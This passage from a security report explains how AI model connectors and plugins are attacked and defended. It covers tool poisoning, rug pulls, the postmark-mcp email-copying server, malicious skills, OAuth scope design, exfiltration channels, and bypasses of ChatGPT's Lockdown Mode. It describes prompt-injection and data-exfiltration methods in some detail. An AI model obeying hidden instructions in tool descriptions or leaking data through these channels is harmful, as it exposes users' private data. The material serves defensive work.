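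In tool poisoning, a malicious developer hides instructions in the same text. The model may follow them even if it never calls the poisoned tool, just as the AMZPRO plugin's description affected unrelated conversations in 2023. The instructions could, for example, make the model misuse another connector that the user trusts. If the developer adds them only after people have reviewed and installed a harmless version, the attack is called a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026) also uses the term for later changes to a server's code, address or dependencies (the outside software it relies on).

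Obvious tool poisoning seems to be rare. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 registry servers and found none. However, the scanner could recover tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, which weakens the evidence. It also looked for known patterns, which a disguised instruction would avoid, and it read published code, while a remote server can send an assistant a description that isn't in that code.

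### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 a developer added one line to an MCP server that sends email, and the server began secretly sending him a copy of every message. Koi, a security company that sells monitoring of software packages, found the change and described the server as the first malicious one seen in real use.

The package, postmark-mcp, had the same name as a server made by Postmark, an email delivery company. Postmark had published its own version on GitHub but not on npm, the package registry where the copy appeared. Postmark's *Security Alert* confirms that the company had nothing to do with the package. The developer had copied Postmark's code and released 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added his address to emails as a blind copy recipient, hidden from the other recipients.

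The assistant had no way to notice the extra recipient. It called the tool with the right recipient and text, the server sent the email, and the tool reported success. An approval prompt wouldn't have helped, because it shows the arguments the model supplies, and the server added the extra recipient after receiving them. No prompt injection was involved, and the tool's description didn't need to change.

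The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17, whereas Koi writes of tools that stay legitimate "for months" before they turn malicious. People downloaded the package 1,643 times in all. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using it and that it was copying between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Those figures rest on assumptions about how many downloads led to active use, and neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim.

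The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies stayed on users' computers. Users had to uninstall it themselves and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

Larger campaigns have used skills, which are packages of written instructions for an assistant, sometimes with programs to run. In February 2026, attackers got at least 1,184 malicious skills into a major marketplace, according to Li and colleagues. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign on the marketplace ClawHub in which skills posing as trading or productivity tools stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Another campaign in July reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. Many of these skills were malicious from the start, so checking for later changes wouldn't have caught them.

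### Connectors that call another AI service

A connector may also pass data to companies that the customer never reviewed. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examined all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 of them, or 39%, probably call a second AI service. Those connectors include 386 tools that probably make such calls, out of 7,517 tools in the directory. The largest group of these tools generates text, images or other media, and others search by meaning, summarise documents or transcribe speech. PromptArmor estimated how likely each tool was to call an AI service, and doesn't report tracing the data.

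Zoom's connector has a tool that searches a user's meetings. When Claude sends it a question, Zoom may pass the question to any of twelve subprocessors, companies it uses to handle its customers' data. If the question contains something confidential from earlier in the conversation, that goes to the subprocessor too.

Companies usually sign a data processing agreement with each supplier that handles personal data for them. It can limit where the supplier keeps the data and for how long, and which subprocessors it may use. An agreement with Anthropic doesn't cover what Zoom does with the data, because Anthropic doesn't run third-party connectors' servers or control how they handle data. The company's agreement with Zoom may cover Zoom's AI subprocessors, but it might not if the company signed it before Zoom added them. PromptArmor warns that a second AI service might process data in a region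 the agreement doesn't allow, keep it for longer or use it for training. The supplier could also switch to a different model without telling anyone.

When an administrator enables an app in a healthcare workspace, ChatGPT may warn about patient data. OpenAI says that acknowledging the warning neither authorises the app to process that data nor changes the customer's Business Associate Agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires. Dartmouth, a US university, treats each connector as a new data flow that needs its own evaluation, including a check of whether the supplier has suitable data agreements.

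### Pinning versions and hashing definitions

Pinning a connector means keeping one exact version of it until somebody chooses to update. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the line of code that copied their email. But a pinned connector doesn't get security fixes either, including the September 2026 fix for MCP's Python kit, so somebody has to check each new version and decide when to install it.

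Pinning works only for a server that runs on the user's own computer, because the developer of a remote server runs the code and can replace it at any time. Even a pinned local server may behave differently if it relies on an outside service that changes.

Some systems also require developers to sign their releases, which proves who published a version. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that a signature doesn't show what the code does with data. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version as easily as the earlier ones.

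The assistant's software can detect changes to a remote connector's tool definitions with a hash, a short value computed from a text. In practice, any edit to the text produces a different hash. The software can store a hash of each definition when someone approves the connector, and stop or ask for a review if the hash later changes. This catches rewritten descriptions and new inputs, but a changed hash doesn't show whether the edit corrected a typo or added a malicious instruction, so a person or another program has to look at every change.

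A connector's past changes aren't enough to decide whether to recheck it. PromptArmor suggests using them to judge how likely the connector is to change again, but Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of registry servers that had changed most would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends checking a description whenever its hash changes, and periodically checking the whole list to cover new servers.

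Hashing tool definitions would not have caught the change to postmark-mcp, because only its code changed. Harmless updates can also change how a tool behaves without changing its definition. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) found that two releases of a standard Git server, used for managing code, could handle the same call differently even though their tool descriptions matched.

One way to detect a change in a tool's behavior is to send it the same test requests at intervals and compare its replies. *ProbeID* (2026) tried this with 59 tools from real servers. After a day, 12 tools gave different replies, but only 4 had changed by more than their normal variation. Three of those 4 belonged to a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change. A malicious tool could also answer the test requests normally. And if a tool secretly copied an email, its reply wouldn't show that.

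### Asking for consent again

Under OAuth, existing users have to approve a new scope before a connector can use it, so the 86 new scopes in PromptArmor's study didn't automatically give connectors more access to those users' accounts. But a new tool that fits within an old scope needs no further approval from the service. For example, if a user has already let a connector change all their files, the developer can add a tool that deletes them.

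Kraishan recommends asking users to consent again when a server moves to a different host. Anthropic already does something similar for connectors in Claude's directory. If a developer changes the address in the listing, existing connections stay on the old address, and users have to add the connector again and sign in to move to the new one.

Assistants could ask for consent after every change to a connector, but most requests would be about minor edits, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Asking only about new write tools, new scopes and new hosts would produce far fewer requests, but it would miss malicious instructions added to an existing tool's description.

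### Blocking new actions by default

ChatGPT can keep a company's custom connectors at the version an administrator approved. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" copy of the tools and their inputs, which changes only when an administrator reviews and publishes an update. New actions start switched off, and ChatGPT shows edits to existing ones side by side with the old text. But tool calls can fail if the live server no longer matches the frozen copy. ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when this happens, so they may first hear about it from a user.

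For some other apps, administrators can choose to block all new actions or allow only new read actions. Either setting would have stopped new write tools from becoming available in those apps unless the company decided to allow them. Neither setting affects actions that are already on, so a rewritten description for an existing tool could presumably still reach the assistant.

### What do the directories check?

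Anthropic and OpenAI both check connectors before listing them, but they treat later changes differently. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and usually lists it as "Community". For the "Verified" label, reviewers also test every tool. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to call tools the user didn't ask for. It also requires separate tools for reading and writing, so that Claude can ask for confirmation before using one kind but not the other.

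After a connector is approved, its developer can change its tools without submitting it again. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up new tools the next time it connected. Anthropic's directory policy provides for ongoing reviews, but changes can reach users before one takes place. Anthropic is stricter with plugins, which are bundles that can include skills and connectors. It says it scans each new version of a plugin's files before publishing it. The scan therefore covers an instruction in one of those files, but not the same instruction in a remote server's tool description.

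OpenAI used to require a new review for any change to a published tool's name, description or inputs, according to a reply in its developer forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. If it applied this rule throughout PromptArmor's study, many of the ChatGPT changes had passed a review by OpenAI, though not by the companies using the connectors. Reviews could be slow. In another thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer reported waiting almost two months to release a small fix.

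By November 2026 OpenAI had replaced this with daily automated scans, described in its *Upload and submit your plugin*. Changes that pass go live without a new submission. If a scan flags a new tool, the tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it, and if it flags an edit to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition. This is faster for developers and still checks rewritten descriptions before they reach users, but it depends on the scanner recognising harmful changes.

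As with the 2023 plugins, the developer can also change what a tool does on the live server without editing the definition that OpenAI approved.

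## How narrow can a connector's permissions be made?

A company can't stop developers from changing their connectors, but it can limit what a changed or hacked connector can reach. This is an application of the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident, an error or an attack. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can affect one another, which matters for an assistant because text from one connector can trigger a call to another.

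For a request to summarise one project folder, least privilege raises five questions.

| Question | Wide answer | Answer that fits the task |
|---|---|---|
| Which data? | Every file the user can open | The files in the folder |
| Which actions? | Read, edit, share and delete | Read |
| Whose identity? | An account that can open everyone's files | The user who asked |
| For how long? | Until somebody revokes access | Until the summary is finished |
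| Who approves? | Nobody, after the first sign-in | The user, before anything is changed or sent |

The services behind the connectors make some of the narrow answers easy to choose and others impossible.

### Which files and messages?

The next table compares the scopes that Google and Microsoft offer with the access the task needs. It includes Gmail because the user may want the summary to cover emails about the project, or to send the summary to someone. Graph is the interface that outside software uses to access Microsoft 365.

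| Scope | What it allows | What the task doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Drive: drive.readonly | Seeing and downloading files | Every file outside the folder |
| Drive: drive.file | Seeing, editing, creating and deleting files used with the app | Editing, creating and deleting |
| Gmail: gmail.readonly | Viewing messages and settings | All mail about other things |
| Gmail: gmail.metadata | Viewing labels and headers, but not the message text | The headers of all other mail |
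| Gmail: gmail.send | Sending email as the user | Sending to anyone else |
| Graph: Files.Read.All | Reading any file the user can open | Every file outside the folder |
| Graph: Sites.Selected | Access to sites an administrator has chosen | The rest of the site |
| Graph: Files.SelectedOperations.Selected | Access to chosen files or folders | Very little, if the administrator grants only reading |

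Suppose the folder holds 20 files and the user can open 20,000. The drive.readonly scope lets the connector read all 20,000, a thousand times as many as it needs. The drive.file scope can limit the connector to the 20 files in the folder, but it also lets the connector delete them.

Google recommends drive.file and, in *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, tells developers not to ask for broad access if their app only handles specific files. But the scope works badly with folders. In *Selecting a folder in the Google Picker with the drive.file scope*, a developer reports that when a user picks a folder, the app gets access to the folder but not to the files in it. The user would have to pick all 20 files, and the app would miss any file a colleague added later. The workaround suggested in the thread is the full "drive" scope, which lets an app read and change everything in the user's Drive, although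 drive.readonly would be enough for a summary.

Gmail has no scope that limits a connector to a single label, correspondent or project. The gmail.metadata scope hides message bodies but still exposes senders, recipients and subject lines. A subject line alone can reveal a login code, as with SearchLeak.

Gmail also has no scope that lets an app create drafts but not send mail. The gmail.compose scope allows both, so a connector that offers the model only a "create draft" tool may hold a token that can send mail. The model can't send anything through that connector, but someone who stole the token could.

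Google classes gmail.send as "sensitive", a step below the "restricted" class that contains gmail.readonly. This makes sense for an app that only sends mail, because it has no private mail to leak. But gmail.send gives an assistant that can already read Drive a way to send data out, which may complete the lethal trifecta. Google classifies each scope separately, so its classes don't reflect the risk of combining them.

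Microsoft's permissions come closest to matching what a task needs. Access to a selected site also covers everything in its child sites, according to Michev.info, but an administrator can instead grant an app access to a single folder. This covers all the files in the folder, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026). However, an administrator has to set this up, whereas users can approve many ordinary scopes themselves.

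Search may not work with the narrower permissions. A reader commenting on a February 2024 post by Microsoft's developer team reported that Graph's search didn't work with Sites.Selected alone and needed permission for all files or all sites. If that is still the case, an assistant could summarize the files in a chosen folder by listing them and opening them one by one, but it couldn't use Graph's search to find a brief that the user had misplaced.

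### Acting as the user or as a service account

A connector can act as the user who is asking or under its own identity, usually called a service account. If it acts as the user, the file store applies that user's permissions to every request, and the assistant can't open anything the user can't.

A service account has its own permissions. Suppose an administrator wants one assistant to answer questions from the whole company, and gives its service account read access to every department's folders. A salesperson asks about a planned reorganisation described in a file that only the personnel department may open. The connector requests the file as the service account, so the file store checks that account's permissions rather than the salesperson's and returns the file. The assistant then summarises it for the salesperson.

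The connector is a confused deputy here, like the office print service that prints a payroll file for any employee, because the file store had no information about who was making the request. This happened without prompt injection or any other attack. It isn't oversharing either, since the permissions on the file were correct.

The connector's developer can prevent this by checking the asker's permissions before returning a file, much as Microsoft's synced connectors do. But each developer has to build the check correctly. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each user their own OAuth token instead of sharing an administrator's. It also suggests separate identities for reading and writing.

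A service account can also have much narrower access than a user. An administrator can share only the project folder with it, which limits access by folder in a way that Google Drive's drive.file scope does not. A hidden instruction in the project brief could then reach the other files in the folder but not the salary letter. This setup is safe only if everyone who can use the connector is allowed to read the whole folder. It also makes incidents harder to investigate, because the file store's log shows the service account's name, not that of the person who asked.

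At the other extreme, Google Workspace has domain-wide delegation, which lets a service account act for any user in an organisation. Anyone who steals that account's key can impersonate any of those users, within the scopes the administrator approved.

### How long does access last?

Login services should issue short-lived access tokens, according to the June rules from Model Context Protocol (2025). If a token lasts an hour, a thief who finds it in a log file has at most an hour to use it.

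This helps much less if the thief also takes the connector's refresh token and keeps renewing access. The rules therefore require login services to rotate refresh tokens for apps that can't keep a secret, such as a program on the user's own computer. With rotation, each refresh token works only once, and the login service replaces it after use. If the thief and the real app both try to use the same token, the login service can detect the second attempt and cut off access.

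A one-off summary doesn't need a refresh token. Under the July 2026 rules, MCP servers should not list offline_access, the scope for refresh tokens, as a required scope. An assistant can still request it, as ChatGPT may do for SharePoint.

Narrow tokens are also easier to revoke. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance points out that revoking a token that carries every permission interrupts everything that depends on it. An administrator who only suspects a theft might put off revoking such a token, but would lose little by revoking one that covers a single folder.

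Revocation can also fail if a server keeps using an old credential. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) advises developers to fetch credentials for each call instead of loading them once when the server starts. It also says that Microsoft issues short-lived, least-privilege tokens even for MCP traffic inside its own network.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

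With an ordinary connector, the assistant's software attaches the token to each request without passing it to the model. But users sometimes paste API keys into a chat, and developers sometimes put them in a prompt or a tool's settings. The key may then end up in conversation histories, logs, the assistant's memory and code that the model writes. An attacker could use an injected instruction to request the key in any later conversation that includes one of those copies.

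A credential vault avoids this by storing the key where the model cannot access it. The model, or the code it writes, specifies only which connector to use. Separate software then adds the key to the request, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector.

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested their company's own vault on September 27, 2026. They ran code in the product's sandbox with access to one connector at a time and made 16 checks, each with an expected result they had written down beforehand. The vault passed all 16:

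- A request to GitHub succeeded although the code making it contained no credential.
- The researchers found no credential among the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs often store them.
- Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no sign of the key.
- A request to OpenAI failed for lack of a key, even while the GitHub connector was attached, so the vault hadn't sent GitHub's key there.

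The other connector, for a US economic data service called FRED, failed because somebody had set the vault to send the key in a request header, but FRED expects it in the web address. No key leaked, but the failure shows that a vault doesn't check whether a connector is set up correctly.

Sixteen checks of one product by its own maker are weak evidence about vaults in general. The researchers didn't test redirects, the theft of refresh tokens, or what happens if an attacker takes over the registered address. A vault also puts many credentials in one place. In 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there and advised them to replace their credentials.

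The researchers also rated eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact, up to a maximum of 25, and reflects the researchers' judgement rather than measurement.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

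Excess permissions improve least because hiding a token doesn't narrow its scopes. In the Drive example, the contractor's hidden paragraph could work without access to the user's token, as long as the model called a tool that used it. The score of 12 for prompt injection may therefore be generous, at least for connectors whose tokens the model already couldn't see.

### What MCP has required since 2024

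MCP had no authorisation rules when Anthropic released it. The maintainers have added to them in each revision since.

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None. Developers had to design their own |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, and labels for tools that are read-only or destructive |
| June 2025 | Clients must say which server a token is for, and servers must reject tokens issued for anything else |
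| November 2025 | Servers can ask for extra scopes when a task needs them. Metadata documents become the recommended way for an app to identify itself |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service answered, if the answer says so, and must not reuse credentials with a different one. Open registration is deprecated |

The June 2025 rule stops a malicious server from using the token it receives to get into another server. It also prohibits a server from passing the assistant's token to the service behind it. A Drive connector therefore involves two tokens, one that the assistant uses to reach the MCP server and another that the server uses to reach Google.

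Narrowing one of these tokens doesn't narrow the other. A server could give the assistant access to a single folder while its own token has the drive.readonly scope. An assistant following a hidden instruction could then reach only that folder, but an attacker who broke into the server could read the user's whole Drive.

The July 2026 check is meant to stop an attacker who runs one login service from obtaining codes issued by another. Dhamsania describes it as required, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check the login service's identity only if the response contains it, and only recommends that login services include it. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a later version is expected to have clients reject responses without it.

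This applies only to servers that use authorisation, which is still optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Local servers that communicate through the computer's input and output streams are supposed to take their credentials from the computer's settings instead.

### Adding a scope during a task

The November 2025 revision made it practical to start with few permissions and add more later. If the user asks the assistant to save its summary in the project folder, this happens:

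1. The assistant calls the server with a token that carries only files:read.
2. The server refuses and names the missing scope, files:write.
3. The client asks the user to approve a new token with both scopes.
4. The client repeats the call with the new token.

The client requests both scopes to keep the one it already had, so permissions tend to accumulate. This process doesn't remove files:write after the assistant saves the summary, so an attacker could use that scope too through the next hidden instruction the assistant reads.

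The starting permissions depend on the server's developer. The server can specify which scopes the client should request. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, because a general-purpose assistant can't determine which ones a particular service needs. If the developer has listed everything the server can do, every user is asked to approve all of it.

MCP's security guidance lists several common mistakes, including using scopes such as "full-access" and combining unrelated permissions to avoid asking again. But it also lets a server request scopes that it expects the client to need soon. Combining permissions and requesting them early both reduce the number of prompts, and the developer has to decide when an early request starts to include unrelated permissions.

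The guidance also warns developers not to rely on scopes alone. A token with files:read shows that the user let the assistant read files, but not that this user may read this particular file. The server has to check the user's access to the file itself, or leave that check to a service that can identify the user.

The same applies to the identifiers that replaced sessions in July 2026, such as the one for a shopping basket. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to read or plant such an identifier and then use it like a password. This works only if the server accepts the identifier without checking who sent it, which MCP prohibits. The guidance recommends storing each identifier with the user's ID from the verified token. But the protocol can't enforce this, and Zhou and colleagues found login flaws in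 every server they tested.

### What can administrators switch off?

PromptArmor's guide lists the connector settings in the main assistants. "Not listed" in the table means the guide doesn't mention such a setting, but one may still exist.

| Setting | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole connectors | Enable or disable each app | Enable or delete each connector | Enable or disable each source |
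| Individual tools | All actions, read only, or a custom selection | Always allow, needs approval, or blocked | Not listed |
| Who can use them | Custom roles | Not listed | Staged rollout to chosen users |
| Tools added later | Allow all, only those that read, or none | Not listed | Not listed |

ChatGPT's apps are on by default in Business workspaces, but in Enterprise and Edu workspaces an administrator has to enable each one.

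For the folder summary, a ChatGPT administrator could enable Google Drive only for the project team, limit it to reading and block new actions. The assistant then couldn't delete or share a file through the connector, even if it tried to follow a hidden instruction to do so. But none of the listed settings limits the connector to one folder, so that limit has to come from the scope or the file store's own permissions.

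These settings don't change the token's scopes, so they can stop a prompt injection but not a thief who uses the token directly, as the Drift attackers did. A narrow scope helps against both. An administrator who has switched off all of a connector's write tools should also check whether the connector still has a write scope.

A "read only" limit also depends on someone having classified each tool correctly, and the label can change later, as it did for some of the tools PromptArmor tracked. Even a tool that only reads can cause harm, such as by leaking data through search queries. A mail connector may also download attachments for the model to read, and a malicious attachment could exploit a flaw in the software that opens it.

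### Does it help to ask a person?

Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access to something. A prescript is meant to leave room for human judgement and so discourage abuse. An approval prompt does much the same for a tool call.

An approval prompt works best when the harm is visible in the tool call. If the contractor's hidden paragraph makes the assistant email the salary letter, the prompt can show an unfamiliar address and a letter the user never asked to send. A user who reads it will probably refuse.

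Other attacks would get past even a user who reads every approval prompt carefully. The postmark-mcp server added its secret recipient after the user had approved the email. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in Copilot's answer, so there was no outgoing tool call to approve. The wording of the prompt matters too. In an example from Model Context Protocol, a server's confirmation prompt reads "Delete 3 files?" without saying which files.

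If ChatGPT asks before every read, summarizing 20 files could require 21 approvals, one to list the files and 20 to open them. The search for the salary letter would be the 22nd request, and it would look much like the others. Many users would have chosen a setting like "Always allow" long before then, so the assistant would run the search without asking.

Official guidance from MCP and Google suggests that people react to how much access they are asked to grant. MCP's guidance warns that users may abandon a sign-in that lists too many scopes, and Google's says that users more readily approve limited, clearly described scopes. Neither gives figures, and both are about signing in, so they don't show how carefully people read repeated requests to approve tool calls.

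A company can avoid most of these prompts by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Kenney and colleagues suggest requiring it for transfers, deletions, publishing outside the company, bulk exports, expensive calls, and changes to permissions or live systems. An ordinary folder summary would need no approvals, so a request to send an email during one would stand out. The search for the salary letter would still go through unseen, so this works only if the assistant cannot send data out without approval.

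### What do narrow permissions cost?

The best argument for broad access is that people often use an assistant to find things they can't locate themselves. Someone who asks "What did we promise this client?" may not know whether the answer is in a contract, an email or a support ticket. The drive.file permission requires them to pick the right file in advance, which they can't do, and an administrator can't know which folder to share.

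Requests for extra permission also interrupt the work. This is a small nuisance for someone at a keyboard, but an automated task that starts when an email arrives may have to wait hours for its owner to approve a new scope.

Broad permissions can make a connector unusable. In *Support Google Drive Integration Using Restricted drive.file OAuth Scope*, a customer of the project-management service Asana writes that their organisation blocks any app that requests full access to Drive. They ask Asana to switch to the narrower drive.file scope so that they can use its integration. This is one customer's complaint, and it doesn't show how many tasks would fail with drive.file.

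A company can set different levels of access for different uses. It could allow whole-drive reading in an assistant that people use to run their own searches and that can't browse the web or send messages. Automated tasks that read outsiders' emails usually need the same few files each time, so they could run under a service account that can open only those files. Software that works out the permissions for each request might eventually make these choices automatically, but for now an administrator has to make them for each connector.

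## Does closing the routes out of the assistant stop leaks?

Even with narrow permissions, an assistant can reach some private data, and an attacker can use a hidden instruction to try to steal it. One defence is to assume that some injections will succeed and remove the outbound channels. The model may then find the salary letter but has no way to send it to the contractor.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the worker won't catch every lie, so the company limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI finds that the most effective injections increasingly resemble this kind of deception. One example from 2025, an email about staff restructuring, worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says that filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious usually miss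 such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

Checking the assistant's answer for leaks doesn't work well either. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed web addresses. Injected instructions made it send an unintended request about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's written answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the leak was in the web request.

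### What are the routes, and how can a developer close them?

| Outbound channel | How data can leave | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded images | In the image's address, as soon as the answer appears | Block outside images, or load only approved ones |
| Links in answers | In the link's address, when the user clicks | Remove outside links, or warn the user before opening them |
| Link previews | In the link's address, when a chat app fetches a preview | Turn off previews for the assistant's messages |
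| Web requests | In the address of a page the assistant opens | Restrict the addresses, or use stored copies of pages |
| Search queries | In the words that reach the search service | Check queries for private data, or search only stored copies |
| Connector writes | In a message, comment or file that an outsider can see | Allow only reading, or ask the user first |
| Code the assistant runs | Over a network connection that the program opens | Run the code without network access |

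Link previews are easy to overlook. PromptArmor notes that people who use an assistant through Slack or Telegram may leak data without clicking anything, because the chat app fetches the link as soon as the assistant replies. Willison (2024) relays Rehberger's suggestion that a program posting to Slack can disable previews for the links it posts.

An assistant's search tool can also leak data. In September 2025 a researcher showed that the search tool in Notion, a note-taking service, accepted web addresses as queries, so an attacker could use it to obtain a company's client data. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses, although ordinary search terms could still leak data.

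### Restricting web addresses

The simplest restriction is a list of trusted sites, but a trusted site may send data on to an untrusted one, as Teams did in EchoLeak. OpenAI gives another example, redirects, where a link to a well-known site immediately leads somewhere else. It also argues that a very strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

Willison describes several other ways such lists have failed:

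- **Claude Cowork**, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that an attacker with an Anthropic account could have the agent upload a user's files to that account.
- **Antigravity**, Google's coding tool, had a default list that included a site where anyone can log incoming requests.
- **Salesforce's Agentforce** could load images from a web domain whose registration had expired. Researchers from Noma Security registered the domain themselves and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from creating links to untrusted sites.

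OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of judging whether the site can be trusted. A separate program, which never sees users' conversations, crawls the web and records the public addresses it finds in an index. ChatGPT can open an address in the index automatically, because one that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

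Claude's web-fetching tool has a similar rule. It can open only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. Until July 2026 it could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's details. Anthropic fixed the problem by removing that ability.

Even a request for an approved page can reveal a little information, because the site's owner learns that the assistant visited it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls OpenAI's check a significant improvement but says small leaks still seem easy. Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check. An earlier version, introduced in December 2023, did not initially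 cover the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode closes many of these channels at once. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it on February 13 for organisations, including companies, schools and healthcare providers. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

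The mode works through fixed restrictions in the software. A hidden instruction can't talk its way past them, because they don't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the main changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
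| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Users can't give it network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse |
| Uploads, memory and image generation | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | No change to its network access |

Stored pages prevent leaks through browsing because no request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's site receives nothing. They don't stop injection, since stored pages can contain hidden instructions too.

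The same reasoning explains the original rule for connectors on personal accounts. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the mode allowed synced connectors but blocked live ones and all connector writes. When ChatGPT searches a synced copy, the query stays with OpenAI. A live search sends the query to an outside service, and a hidden instruction may have influenced the query's wording.

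Personal users can no longer benefit from the exception for synced connectors because OpenAI has withdrawn sync that individuals set up for themselves, according to its *Troubleshooting apps in ChatGPT*. For these accounts, the mode now blocks live access and writes when they "conflict with its security protections". A personal user who turns the mode on will probably lose most connectors.

### Which apps can a company leave on?

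In a company-managed workspace, an administrator creates a role with Lockdown Mode's restrictions, assigns people to it, and decides which apps and actions they need. The mode doesn't automatically switch off every app. OpenAI sorts those apps and actions into two levels of risk, and the table gives examples.

| Risk | App or action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through an untrusted app | Asking an unknown developer's connector for the weather |
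| High | Writing through a trusted app when an outsider might see the result | Posting in a Slack channel shared with customers |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Commenting on a ticket that only staff can open |
| Medium | Reading through a trusted app | Opening a file in the company's Google Drive |
| Medium | Searching an index that an administrator manages | Searching a stored copy of company files |

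OpenAI advises against everything in the high level. There is no low level, because even a read-only connector may give an attacker something worth stealing. Whether people in Lockdown Mode can use the indexes in the last row depends on the workspace, the source and the security policy.

These levels depend mainly on who can see what an action does, but a write that seems to have limited visibility can still leak data. Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork, for example, could email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these emails could include external images. When the user opened such an email, the image request could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

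### "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels alongside Lockdown Mode. They mark some features of ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas web browser that carry risks the industry hasn't fully addressed, most commonly prompt injection. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where a developer can give the agent internet access. The developer can read about the risks there and limit which sites the agent may contact.

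A label informs the user but doesn't block anything. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* also says that the company's standard warranties don't cover labelled features. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. A missing label therefore reflects OpenAI's judgement at the time and doesn't guarantee that a feature is safe.

### Two attacks that got past the controls

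On September 26, 2025, before Lockdown Mode existed, the security company Radware told OpenAI about an attack called ZombieAgent. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, and Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around that restriction. An attacker could send an email and wait for the user to ask ChatGPT to do something in Gmail. Before the user saw an answer, the data left through OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network wouldn't have seen the request.

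Radware also used ChatGPT's memory to make the leak continue in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat where ChatGPT had already used a connector, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connector afterwards. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, 81 days after Radware reported it. Lockdown Mode should block attacks of this kind because it uses stored pages, and the attacks depend on live requests to the attacker's site.

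The second attack worked against Lockdown Mode. It used a flaw in ChatGPT's web page preview feature that let a page escape its sandbox. An attacker could then take data from a chat, and in the desktop app this didn't require a click. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported the flaw on November 5. Check Point, the security company that found it, had told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI fixed it on September 18. A week before the article, Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same feature that could let an attacker take over a user's account.

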